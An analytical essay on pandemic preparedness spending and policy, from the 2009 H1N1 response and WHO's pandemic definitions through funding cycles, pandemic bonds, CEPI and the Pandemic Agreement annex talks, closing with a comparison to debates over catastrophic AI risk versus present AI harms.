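On the figures that Jamison and colleagues gave the Copenhagen Consensus in 2008, the $7 billion would have paid for seven years of a tuberculosis programme that averts 30 million DALYs a year. The total, 210 million DALYs, is about the number lost to COVID-19 worldwide in 2021. This comparison overstates what Americans gave up, since Congress was unlikely to spend the money on tuberculosis patients abroad, and some of the preparedness spending had lasting value. Still, a stockpile needs a substantial chance of being useful to match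 the value of treatment that works every year.

Bonneux and Van Damme put most of the blame on influenza specialists, who compete with other specialists for attention, budgets and grants. In their view, the drug industry and the media merely took advantage. They wanted generalists to make the recommendations, on the model of the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), the British body that judges which treatments are worth paying for. Disease experts would supply evidence to an independent team, which would be accountable for its advice to policy makers.

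Bonneux and Van Damme also wanted fewer plans for influenza and more general capacity: surveillance for any disease, people able to assess a new risk and explain it to the public, and a health service able to respond. Governments would then adapt their response to what they observed about a virus. Bonneux and Van Damme believed this would put no lives at risk, because they saw no reason to expect the next pandemic to be worse than those of 1957 and 1968.

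### Four kinds of outbreak

Doshi, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected less to the money than to the single scenario behind it. He proposed sorting outbreaks by how many people they infect and how ill those people become.

| | Mostly mild | Mostly severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Infects many** | Influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 | Influenza pandemic of 1918 |
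| **Infects few** | H1N2 influenza, since 1988 | SARS; H5N1 influenza, since 1997 |

Governments had planned almost entirely for a repeat of 1918, so they had only one response ready. They used it in 2003 for SARS, which infected 8,096 people and killed about a tenth of them. The outbreak cost at least $18 billion, and Doshi attributed that cost to the response, not the virus. Governments used the same response in 2009 for a virus that infected many people but made few of them seriously ill. Doshi warned that a public that has lived through false alarms may ignore a real one.

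The grid is easier to use after an outbreak than in its first weeks, when nobody knows how severe the disease will be. Doshi wrote his article during the 2009 pandemic and accepted that the early measures might prove well worth taking if the virus turned severe. The grid also contains no probabilities. A few events in the 1918 cell account for most of the expected deaths, even though most new viruses belong outside it, as he argued. His argument is therefore stronger as advice on how to respond to a new outbreak than as a guide to dividing a budget in advance.

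### What counts as a pandemic

From 2003, the WHO website described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase on 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter. Critics at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, took this as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe. WHO replied that the phrase was never a formal definition.

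*The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (Doshi, 2011) concluded that both sides were partly right. WHO had not changed its definition of pandemic influenza because, despite ten years of guidelines, it had never had one. It had defined only phases of alert. Phase 6, the pandemic phase, required community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions but no particular level of severity. WHO did, however, change which viruses qualified. The 2005 guidelines required a new subtype, which the swine flu virus was not, while the 2009 guidelines required only a new mixture of genes from existing viruses.

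In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010), Margaret Chan pointed out that her staff had finished those guidelines in February 2009, after two years of consultation and before anyone knew of the virus. This is a good answer to the charge that WHO rewrote the rules to fit swine flu.

Some governments had signed advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared a phase 6 pandemic. The governments wanted protection against a disaster, but the declaration depended on how widely a virus had spread, regardless of how dangerous it was. Doshi thought "pandemic" had to imply severity, since otherwise there was no reason to have pandemic plans separate from those for ordinary influenza.

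Kelly defended the classical definition, which depends on spread alone. In *Pandemic influenza and its definitional implications* (2011), Barnett expected a global test of severity to be hard to apply, because the same virus can do far more harm where people are more vulnerable or health services are weaker. He preferred to let each country judge severity.

WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of the committee that reviewed its response to swine flu, found that the disease's severity was still very uncertain when countries needed to order vaccines. Contracts that took effect only after severity was proven would have saved money in 2009, but they would have delayed the vaccine in a pandemic like that of 1918.

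### The advisers' ties to industry

Deborah Cohen of the BMJ, a British medical journal, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism examined who had advised WHO. In guidance published in 2004, WHO told countries that wanted antivirals for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, the influenza expert who wrote the section on antivirals, confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir, was paying him at the time for lectures and consultancy. The experts who wrote two other sections had also done paid work for drug companies. They had disclosed such ties in medical journals, but WHO did not mention the ties in the guidance.

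WHO prepared its first pandemic plan in 1999 with a group of influenza scientists that was funded entirely by Roche and other manufacturers. It also kept secret the names of the 16 members of the Emergency Committee that advised Director-General Margaret Chan on declaring the 2009 H1N1 pandemic.

Fear of a pandemic could sway officials without any payment from industry. In 1999 an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, the main rival to oseltamivir, but the agency's managers approved it. Michael Elashoff, the agency's statistician for the review, told Cohen and Carter that the managers wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic, and that "it wasn't a scientific decision".

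WHO said it regretted not publishing the advisers' interests with the 2004 guidance, CIDRAP News reported in *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010). It said it had withheld the committee's names to protect members from commercial and political pressure. Chan promised stricter rules but said commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second".

The review committee saw internal documents, interviewed staff and company representatives, and found no sign that industry had influenced WHO. It noted that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, which makes it unlikely that WHO wanted to trigger contracts early. But it criticized how WHO handled conflicts of interest. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser to it had declared potential conflicts, and WHO had excluded none of them.

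The review was not fully independent. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of its 29 members came from the same WHO roster of experts that supplied the Emergency Committee, and one of them chaired that committee. He later left the review.

Bonneux and Van Damme accused influenza specialists of overrating their own subject, which an honest specialist with no industry money can do. Even a completely independent review that cleared WHO of corruption would therefore not have answered them. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the 2011 review committee, had made much the same point in the 1970s, when he and Richard Neustadt studied an American campaign against an earlier swine flu. They warned that expert panels drift towards "group think" and wanted scientists from outside influenza research to check the reasoning. Doshi observed that Fineberg's committee asked only for an appropriate range of expertise, and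 did not say whether this should include general practitioners or health economists.

### Was it a bad bet?

Before 2009, supporters of preparedness had compared it to fire insurance, which is not a waste of money just because the house never burns down. The review committee likewise held that critics should judge officials only by what the officials could have known at the time.

The mild outcome in 2009 was also weak evidence about the next pandemic. Suppose one analyst thinks a quarter of influenza pandemics are severe and another thinks one in twenty are. The first gives a mild pandemic a 75% chance and the second gives it 95%, so a mild outcome favours the second view by only about 1.3 to one. The committee similarly thought four pandemics were too few to establish the apparent decline in severity from 1918 to 2009.

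Plans and drugs intended for H5N1 could also be useful against other influenza viruses. WHO distributed more than 3 million courses of antivirals to 72 countries during the 2009 pandemic. It is unclear how much good they did, because the evidence that these drugs prevent deaths was poor.

None of this shows that governments spent the right amount. Judging whether insurance is overpriced requires comparing the premium with the expected loss it covers, which the committee did not attempt. Fineberg wrote in his preface that it had not evaluated the cost-effectiveness of the response, yet he also assured readers that none of its recommendations would cost more than "the cost of doing nothing". The committee explained that public health officials prefer to "err on the side of safety". But money spent on safety from influenza is not available for measles or tuberculosis, where the same principle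 would mean spending more. Bonneux and Van Damme had raised this objection in 2006, and the defenders did not answer it.

### What COVID-19 refuted

COVID-19 was far deadlier than the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, contrary to the expectation that the next pandemic would be no worse. Its toll was two and a half to three times the 7.4 million deaths that WHO had told countries to prepare for, a figure critics had cited as exaggerated. The toll fell within Nabarro's wide range.

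By the calculation used for 2009, a severe pandemic favours, by five to one, the analyst who expected a quarter of pandemics to be severe. This applies only if coronavirus and influenza pandemics are about equally likely to be severe, and nobody knows whether they are. Bonneux and Van Damme could reply that they were writing about influenza, and that in 2010 they had called SARS scary because its virus was unknown. But then they made the same mistake as the planners they criticised, by assuming that the next pandemic would be influenza.

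Their belief that governments could safely wait and adapt also looks weaker. Doshi had written that if a truly severe pandemic came, few people would need convincing to act. That may be so, but by then it is too late to train contact tracers or build laboratories, so an adaptive response works only if someone has funded that capacity beforehand.

The pandemic strengthened the call for generic capacity. Oseltamivir acts on influenza viruses, so the stockpiles could not help against a coronavirus, whereas surveillance and laboratories would help against almost any new disease. Critics and defenders wanted many of the same things. The review committee also asked governments to strengthen surveillance and health systems, and wanted plans flexible enough for different scenarios.

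If a body like NICE had made the decision, as proposed, and followed the published cost-effectiveness ratios, it might well have approved the antiviral stockpiles that Bonneux and Van Damme thought wasteful and passed over the generic capacity they wanted. By 2009 economists had published favourable ratios for stockpiles in Britain and the Netherlands, but hardly any ratios for surveillance or contact tracing. To choose differently, the body's members would have had to question the evidence that the drugs prevented deaths, as the Cochrane reviewers later did.

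### Planning for the reasonable worst case

Many governments keep a register of national risks, such as floods, terrorist attacks and epidemics. British officials placed each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. For each they wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a very bad version of the event that leaves out the most far-fetched possibilities. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) tabulates the scenarios from the 2014, 2016 and 2019 assessments.

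Planning around a single scenario gives hospitals, councils and police forces the same emergency to prepare for, and nobody has to estimate a whole exceedance curve. But a scenario is only one point on that curve. On Madhav and colleagues' figures, a planner might choose a pandemic with 25 million deaths worldwide, which has a yearly chance of 2.6%. Multiplying the two gives 650,000 deaths a year, about a quarter of the expected annual deaths from the whole curve. A single scenario also fixes the kind of disease, so officials who write one about influenza will tend to buy what works against influenza.

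Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019, many people at home and abroad had believed it was among the best-prepared countries. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government had never properly tested it. When COVID-19 came, ministers neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and they eventually abandoned it.

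According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, the inquiry criticised officials for relying too much on the influenza scenario in the risk assessment and for planning more to cope with a disease's effects than to stop its spread. The two faults may be connected. Planners who start from a fixed number of infections have reason to ask how many beds and mortuary spaces the country will need, but little reason to ask whether it could prevent the infections. Britain had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly.

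Bonneux and Van Damme had objected that worst-case planning made governments spend too much. The inquiry criticized British officials for planning for too few kinds of bad scenario and committing too few resources to the plans. Both criticisms can be true, because a government can overspend on a drug stockpile and underspend on contact tracing in the same year.

Hallett also described how poor health before the pandemic had left the country vulnerable. Heart disease, diabetes and obesity were common, health improvement had slowed, and hospitals and social care were running close to capacity. This gives some support to the generalists, since spending on these problems would have saved lives in normal years and reduced the harm from COVID-19.

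Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of risks. She also wanted them to hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and bring in outside experts to guard against groupthink. The UK government replied that it had already strengthened its national risk assessment with more outside challenge.

Hallett's language was closer to that of 2005 in one respect. She said another pandemic was a matter of "when" and was likely in the near to medium future, but gave no yearly probability, so a finance ministry could not use her statement to work out how much to spend. The independent body she proposed also would not work this out in the way Bonneux and Van Damme had wanted. It would advise ministers on preparing for emergencies, without having to judge whether the same money would save more lives if spent on cancer care.

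## What was spent on preparedness, and why estimates did not move the money

Finance ministries could have found a yearly figure to budget with in the World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012), although Baroness Hallett did not give them one. The Bank estimated that an influenza pandemic like that of 1918 would cost $3 trillion and had a 1% chance of happening each year, which gives an expected annual loss of $30 billion. Larger estimates followed, several of them before COVID-19. Because these estimates were available, how donors spent their money in those years is evidence on why pandemics received so little of it.

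If preparedness spending was low because nobody had estimated the risk, it should have risen once estimates appeared. If spending instead depended on what politicians gain and lose by it, it should have risen after outbreaks and then fallen regardless of the estimates, a pattern known as panic and neglect.

### The record from SARS to 2019

No single account of preparedness spending exists for these years, and totals differ even for emergencies. Quirk and colleagues (2021, *BMJ Global Health*) found that totals for international Ebola funding ranged from $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion across aid databases, and that the total from published articles and reports was higher still.

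The big international programme of these years was a response to H5N1 avian influenza, not to SARS. Olga Jonas, who coordinated the World Bank's part, described the programme in *Pandemic Risk* (Jonas, 2013). From 2005, 36 donors put up about $4 billion to help more than 100 developing countries. The World Bank supplied $1.3 billion of this, largely as loans. The United States, Japan and the European Commission gave 88% of the grants. Much of the work concerned poultry and veterinary services, because the virus lived in birds.

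Support for preparedness began to fade in 2008. Aid had peaked at $1 billion a year, and it fell to less than $450 million after the mild pandemic of 2009. Jonas expected it to fall further because most of it came from aid budgets already under pressure.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs the Global Burden of Disease study, uses a narrower measure that covers health aid to help low- and middle-income countries write response plans, train staff and keep services running in a pandemic. IHME's *Investing in Pandemic Preparedness* (2020) put this aid at $374 million in 2019, under 1% of the $41 billion that donors gave for health. Neither series includes what governments spent at home, for example on the American and British stockpiles of influenza drugs.

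Two other figures are less precise. *Study finds donor funds fall short key global health functions* (2015), a summary of research from the University of California, San Francisco, puts donors' spending on all cross-border health risks at less than $1 billion in 2013. *Global Health Threats of the 21st Century*, an article from the time of the West African Ebola epidemic, puts global spending on pandemic prevention at about $500 million a year.

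Three new channels for preparedness funding opened in the 2010s. The Global Health Security Agenda is a partnership of governments that help each other meet the standards in the International Health Regulations. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was a kind of insurance for poor countries. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccine research on diseases that threaten to spread but offer companies little profit.

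| Period | Money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2005 | Avian influenza programme | About $4 billion in all | Grants and loans to developing countries, for animal as well as human health |
| Peak, after the 2009 pandemic began | Aid for prevention and preparedness | $1 billion a year | Support for developing countries |
| About 2013 | Aid for prevention and preparedness | Under $450 million a year | The same, after the alarm had passed |
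| 2013 | Cross-border health risks | Under $1 billion | All donor money for such risks |
| 2014 | Preventing pandemics | About $500 million a year | A rough world total |
| 2015–19 | Global Health Security Agenda | About $1 billion over five years | The American commitment only |
| 2017 | Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility | Up to $425 million | Insurance cover, payable only if an outbreak met set conditions |
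| 2017 | CEPI | $1 billion over five years | A fundraising target |
| 2019 | Preparedness aid | $374 million | IHME's count of health aid |

The rows cannot be added together because they mix spending with pledges, insurance cover and a target. IHME's *Global health financing hits record high, historical gaps persist* (2023) gives a better idea of the long-run level. It puts aid for the health response to COVID-19 at $37.8 billion in 2020 and 2021, 810% more than all preparedness aid from 2000 to 2019. Dividing $37.8 billion by 9.1 gives about $4.2 billion in preparedness aid over those twenty years, or a little over $200 million a year.

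### What the reports asked for

In a 2012 study, the World Bank estimated that bringing public health and veterinary services in 139 developing countries up to international standards would cost $1.9 billion a year if animal diseases were not widespread and $3.4 billion if they were. The study broke the cost down by task, using national plans for avian influenza and assessments of veterinary services. An earlier estimate of $1.3 billion a year, prepared for a ministers' meeting in 2008, had no such breakdown.

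The systems would cost $3.4 billion a year, compared with an expected annual loss of $30 billion from severe pandemics, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented about one severe pandemic in nine (3.4 / 30 = 11%). In a similar calculation for mild pandemics, the World Bank found a yearly return of 44% if the spending prevented half of them and 14% if it prevented one in five.

Nobody knew how many pandemics better laboratories and veterinary services would prevent, and the World Bank's study did not show that they were likely to prevent one in nine. The estimated loss from a pandemic was better supported than the chance of preventing one. The quick containment of SARS is encouraging, but HIV spread undetected for decades, and influenza spreads much faster than either.

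*Global Health Threats of the 21st Century* updated the expected loss to $36 billion a year and concluded that spending up to that amount would be justified. That is true only if the money would remove the whole risk. Spending that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth at most $3.6 billion. The article recommended spending only $3.4 billion, about seven times its estimate of what the world was spending.

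In 2016 the Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future, in *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security*, asked for an extra $4.5 billion a year, or 65 cents per person worldwide. It compared this with an expected loss from pandemics of more than $60 billion a year, twice the World Bank's figure, although the Commission's simulations used the Bank's parameters. Of the $4.5 billion, $3.4 billion would strengthen public health in low- and middle-income countries and $1 billion would pay for research on vaccines, drugs and tests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *World economy could buckle under the strain of major disease outbreak*. The rest would go to WHO and emergency funds.

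The Commission also compared pandemics with banking crises. After the crash of 2008, regulators made the world's 27 largest banks hold more capital against losses. The rule's direct cost was about $17 billion, nearly four times the yearly sum the Commission wanted for pandemics. Finance ministries were therefore willing to impose large costs to avoid a rare disaster, at least soon after one had happened.

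The Commission told readers who doubted the estimates that overspending would do little harm. If the threat turned out smaller than feared, the world would still have better clinics and surveillance, which help against tuberculosis and malaria. This reply leaves out opportunity cost. Malaria aid came to $4.7 billion over 2018 and 2019, according to Think Global Health's *Avoiding health spending panic and neglect*, an article by IHME staff. The $3.4 billion would have exceeded a year's malaria aid by nearly half, and if the pandemic threat had proved small, better clinics might have saved fewer lives than bed nets.

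Peter Sands, who chaired the Commission, went on to lead the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness. Its report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), estimated that better preparedness might cost under $1 per person per year in countries whose health systems worked reasonably well, and more in countries with large gaps in basic care. National budgets could cover most of these sums, so the group put more weight on persuading governments than on producing another estimate of the loss.

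The last warning came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up in 2018. In September 2019, about three months before the first known cases of COVID-19, its report *A World at Risk* described a fast-moving respiratory virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world's income. The World Bank had published much the same economic figure in 2008. The Board asked heads of government to commit money to preparedness and maintain the funding between emergencies.

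### Money followed outbreaks

Every count of spending is far below what the reports recommended. The year after the World Bank published its estimate, aid was under $450 million. The $500 million of 2014 was about 15% of the $3.4 billion, and IHME's $374 million for 2019 was 11%. IHME highlights increases in 2010, after swine flu, and in 2014 and 2015, during the Ebola epidemic, but none just after the estimates of 2012 or 2016.

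The American government and its partners launched the Global Health Security Agenda in February 2014, weeks before doctors identified Ebola in Guinea, so fear of that epidemic did not prompt the plan. But most of the money came because of the epidemic. The United States put in roughly $1 billion, which came from the emergency funding that Congress approved for Ebola at the end of the year.

Neglect between outbreaks was only partial. International funding for the global side of health work, which includes research, outbreak control and the bodies that coordinate them, rose by $1.4 billion between 2013 and 2015, to $7.3 billion. It was $7.0 billion in 2017, so donors had kept nearly four-fifths of the increase. IHME's figure for preparedness in 2019 was also close to the highest in its series, though the chart's scale goes up to only $400 million. Aid seems to have risen in steps after outbreaks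 and then stayed roughly level, well short of what was needed. Yamey, Schäferhoff, Aars and colleagues nonetheless judged in *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* (2017) that the world was once again in a phase of neglect.

Outbreaks prompted estimates as well as money, so the timing of funding does not fully show whether the estimates had an effect. The World Bank calculated its $3 trillion figure during the alarm over avian influenza, and the 2016 Commission met because of Ebola. The reports may have contributed to some of the funding that followed Ebola, and aid might have been even lower without them.

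A minister can easily ignore a figure in a report, but when Madhav and colleagues blamed missing probabilities, they had in mind planners who routinely use exceedance curves, as flood engineers do. Nobody tried this with international health aid before 2020. The record is therefore evidence against the idea that publishing an expected loss would be enough, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a treasury had to budget for one.

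Donors may also have believed the estimates but doubted that the proposed spending would work. IHME staff writing in Think Global Health cite comparisons between countries in which the usual measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, did not predict how well a country came through COVID-19. Trust in government was a better predictor. If that is right, the low spending of the 2010s led to fewer deaths than it seems. But the comparisons cover how countries fared once the virus had arrived, so they cannot show whether a laboratory near the source could have stopped a pandemic. The World Bank expected most of the benefit to come from that kind of early containment. The IHME staff still want more money for preparedness, but they want it spent on plans that people can carry out.

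### Pandemic bonds and a vaccine fund

A World Bank emergency facility was based directly on the probability of a pandemic. The 2016 Commission had backed a $1 billion facility, Medical Xpress (2016) reported, but the version that opened in 2017 offered poor countries up to $425 million of insurance cover. Investors bought high-interest bonds and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions in the contract. Donors paid for the cover. AIR Worldwide, the firm whose results Fan, Jamison and Summers had used, modelled the risk.

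Here an estimate did move money, since investors would not have bought the bonds without one. But they wanted payout triggers that nobody could dispute, so the contract required set numbers of deaths, cross-border spread and a minimum waiting period. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* (2019) records more than 2,000 deaths from Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo by mid-September 2019. The insurance paid nothing, because the virus had hardly crossed the border, and the Bank sent a smaller sum from a separate cash fund instead.

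The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid out for COVID-19 in April 2020, after the virus had reached nearly every country. The $196 million went to 64 countries, or about $3 million each, and the Bank did not renew the scheme. A modest reserve that officials could release on their own judgement, like WHO's contingency fund, would have better served a country that needed tests and protective equipment in February. Insurance also pays for the response and does not help a country detect the outbreak.

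CEPI did better. Governments, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, launched it in January 2017 with about $460 million toward a target that Yamey and colleagues give as $1 billion over five years. Its first research was on Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a coronavirus. In January 2020, within two weeks of Chinese scientists publishing the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus, CEPI was funding vaccines against it, including Moderna's.

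CEPI's founders were reacting to Ebola, for which no approved vaccine had been ready, but they raised the money in a quiet year and committed it for several years ahead. This steady funding gave scientists contracts and laboratories to build on, so it was probably worth more in 2020 than a larger sum raised in a hurry.

### Why prevention brings politicians little reward

In Jonas's example, an outbreak of avian influenza costs the farmer and the veterinary service about $3 per chicken, while the loss to the wider community is more than $10. A farmer who weighs only his own loss will spend too little on preventing disease. Governments have the same incentive to spend too little on laboratories in poor countries, because the laboratories mostly protect people elsewhere.

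Donors are tempted to wait for each other to pay. A country with 2% of the world's income would bear roughly 2% of the loss from a pandemic, or $600 million a year on the World Bank's figures. If it paid the $3.4 billion for preparedness by itself, it would spend more than it saved, and it would be protected anyway if others paid.

Shared benefits do not fully explain the behaviour of the largest countries, though. The United States has about a quarter of the world's income, so its share of the $30 billion loss would be around $7.5 billion a year. It could have paid the entire $3.4 billion and still gained if the new systems prevented a little under half the loss. Jonas noted that the avian influenza programme, for which the United States gave $1.6 billion of the $2.6 billion in grants, had come close to a single country paying for everyone. That willingness to pay faded along with the fear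 of H5N1.

Another reason, which Madhav and colleagues also gave, is that preparedness lacks visible results. As Sands put it, "the mark of success is that nothing happens". If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance each year, a leader with a four-year term has a 96% chance of leaving office without one. Leaders therefore usually have no visible result to show for raising the budget and face no consequences for cutting it.

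Jonas contrasts this with fire brigades. A government that closed the fire service because there had been no recent fires would not last long. But every town sees fires, and building codes, inspections and insurance discounts reward people for preparing. Nothing comparable existed for pandemics. Children have the most to gain from prevention, because they have the most years ahead of them in which a pandemic could strike, but they don't vote.

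The best evidence on how voters respond to preparedness spending comes from American natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential votes with federal disaster spending by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, which gave presidents an electoral reason to favor relief. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

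The result may not fully carry over to pandemics. Hurricane relief goes to particular towns, whereas a pandemic affects everyone at once and can turn voters against whoever is in power. Voters may also be poorly informed more than short-sighted, since they can see a relief payment but cannot easily tell a sound flood defence from a wasteful one. If so, clear public information about a country's preparedness could change how voters reward spending on it. The incentive to fund surveillance abroad is probably weaker than the incentive to fund American flood defences, because the laboratories are in other countries.

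Health ministries are also biased toward treating people who are already ill. Most of their leaders are doctors trained to do this, and current patients put constant pressure on their budgets, so ministers whose wards are full see keeping beds in reserve as waste. Jonas thought pandemics were also neglected because responsibility was split between human health and veterinary services, which needed to work together but competed for money.

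The 2017 working group proposed changing governments' incentives. Sands suggested indices that would show investors how vulnerable each country was to an outbreak and how well it had prepared, so that governments that neglected preparedness would lose investment. The indices would still require estimates, but they would give governments a reason to act on them. However, a poor country with a bad score could lose investment that would have helped pay for its laboratories.

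### After COVID-19

COVID-19 increased both fear of pandemics and evidence of the risk, so we can't tell from the surge in funding which of the two drove it. The years since are more informative, because estimates of the risk rose while fear faded.

International health support surged, reaching $91.6 billion over 2020–23 by one later total, though such totals depend heavily on what they include. IHME's *Pandemic preparedness and response* (2024) shows aid for preparedness itself rising to a peak of a little over $1 billion in 2020. IHME's summary puts this at less than 1% of that year's health aid, which cannot be right, since IHME counts only $67.4 billion in total health aid for 2021.

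The emergency also drew attention away from other diseases. Malaria aid was 3.5% lower in 2020–21 than in the two years before, and aid for reproductive and maternal health was 7.5% lower. Bonneux and Van Damme had warned that panic would cause deaths elsewhere, and these falls are modest evidence for that warning. But total health aid rose substantially in the same years, so the COVID-19 money was mostly new.

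Requests grew faster than spending. A panel that advised the G20 called for an extra $15 billion a year for five years. The World Bank's *One Health approach can prevent the next pandemic* (2022) put the cost of prevention alone at $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year, about three times the top of the Bank's 2012 range. WHO and the World Bank estimated that poor and middle-income countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year from international sources to be properly prepared.

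The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, was the main attempt to meet that need. It opened in 2022 and gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. Unlike the insurance scheme, it pays before an outbreak. Its first donors pledged about $1.5 billion, roughly a seventh of one year's estimated need. By early 2025 it had awarded $885 million for projects in 75 countries. The fund is an improvement on the 2010s, when no permanent fund of this kind existed, but donors must decide every few years whether to refill it.

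In January 2025 President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been the largest source of preparedness aid; Germany and the Gates Foundation were also major sources. On the World Bank's figures, the United States was also the only country that could plausibly have gained by paying for the whole system. Losing its money and its laboratories' cooperation is more serious than losing any other member would be.

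IHME's *Financing Global Health* for 2025 estimated that health aid as a whole then fell by about a fifth in a single year, to $39 billion, mostly because of American cuts. Britain, France and Germany cut too. These reductions hit HIV and malaria programmes at least as hard as preparedness, so they are poor evidence that governments had forgotten pandemics in particular. They do show that preparedness had no protection of its own when aid budgets fell. Jonas had warned in 2013 that it depended on those budgets.

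On balance, the record fits the incentive explanation better. An estimate of the yearly loss had been in print since 2012, and later estimates were larger and more detailed, but funding still rose with outbreaks and stalled between them. Better estimates were probably necessary for some of what donors built, though. CEPI and the Pandemic Fund each had a published sum to aim at, and no one could have sold pandemic bonds without a model.

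### An agreement without its annex

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO describes as the first of its kind. The United States had already left the negotiations. The Assembly deferred the hardest question, what a country should receive in return for sharing a dangerous virus, to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that the agreement cannot operate without this annex.

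The dispute goes back to avian influenza. Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories because it expected little access to the vaccines that companies might develop from them. Countries reached a deal on influenza viruses in 2011 after long negotiations. The annex would extend a similar bargain to other pathogens, giving scientists quick access to samples and genetic sequences, and countries fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that follow. Detection is again the difficulty, because the country that finds a virus bears the cost and the trade restrictions while companies elsewhere sell the products.

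African governments argue that access to samples and data must stand on an equal footing with the benefits of sharing them. They propose a "federated model", in which samples and data stay with countries or regional centres. A manufacturer that wanted them would accept a data agreement with the centre and sign a contract with WHO to share benefits. Others doubt this would work, because companies may be able to get a virus's genetic sequence anyway. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding data somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly only when they can see what they get in return. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said that no one wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

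Better estimates of the expected loss from a pandemic would do little to end the talks on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), because the two sides disagree about who gets what, not about how deadly a pandemic could be. Governments are not neglecting the issue in the usual sense, since they have been negotiating for more than a year. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, the September 2026 round ended without consensus, but delegates thought positions were moving closer. They were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes.

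Another round of negotiations ran from 2 to 13 November 2026, with France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, proposed as a new co-chair. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, told negotiators that they needed a working system they could strengthen later, not a perfect one. They did not finish, and according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now intend to submit the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, two years after the Assembly adopted the agreement.

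## What the pandemic record suggests about catastrophic AI risk and present AI harms

People who set policy on artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice like the one between malaria and pandemics. Criminals already use AI for fraud, some hiring software discriminates against applicants, chatbots give unsafe advice, and workers worry about losing their jobs. Many AI researchers also think a future system could escape human control and cause a disaster, possibly one that kills everyone. Regulators, researchers and donors have limited time and money, and they disagree about how much should go to each problem.

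### The argument since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and that society should not let AI catch it off guard in the same way. He also called for action on the harms AI already causes.

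Governments knew about pandemics before COVID-19 but lacked steady funding to prepare for them because of the cycle of panic and neglect. Even if leaders accept a warning about AI, it may therefore achieve less than Hendrycks hoped.

A few weeks later an editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, objected that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and engineers decide which risks count. An essay on fast.ai, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), asked whether the threat was as pressing as the pandemic then under way. It argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry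 leaders among them should shut down their data centres.

That is a fair challenge to the company heads. But work on a danger may need to start before the danger is imminent, as the shortage of laboratories and contact tracers in early 2020 showed.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered *Nature* with the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He concluded that people who dismiss extinction carry a heavier burden of proof than people who warn of it, because a wrong dismissal could lead to eight billion deaths. His rule covers when to take a danger seriously, but not how much to spend on it. Bonneux and Van Damme complained that influenza planners who fixed on the worst case stopped asking what else the money could do. Price thought the same institutions should deal with both extinction risk and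 present harms.

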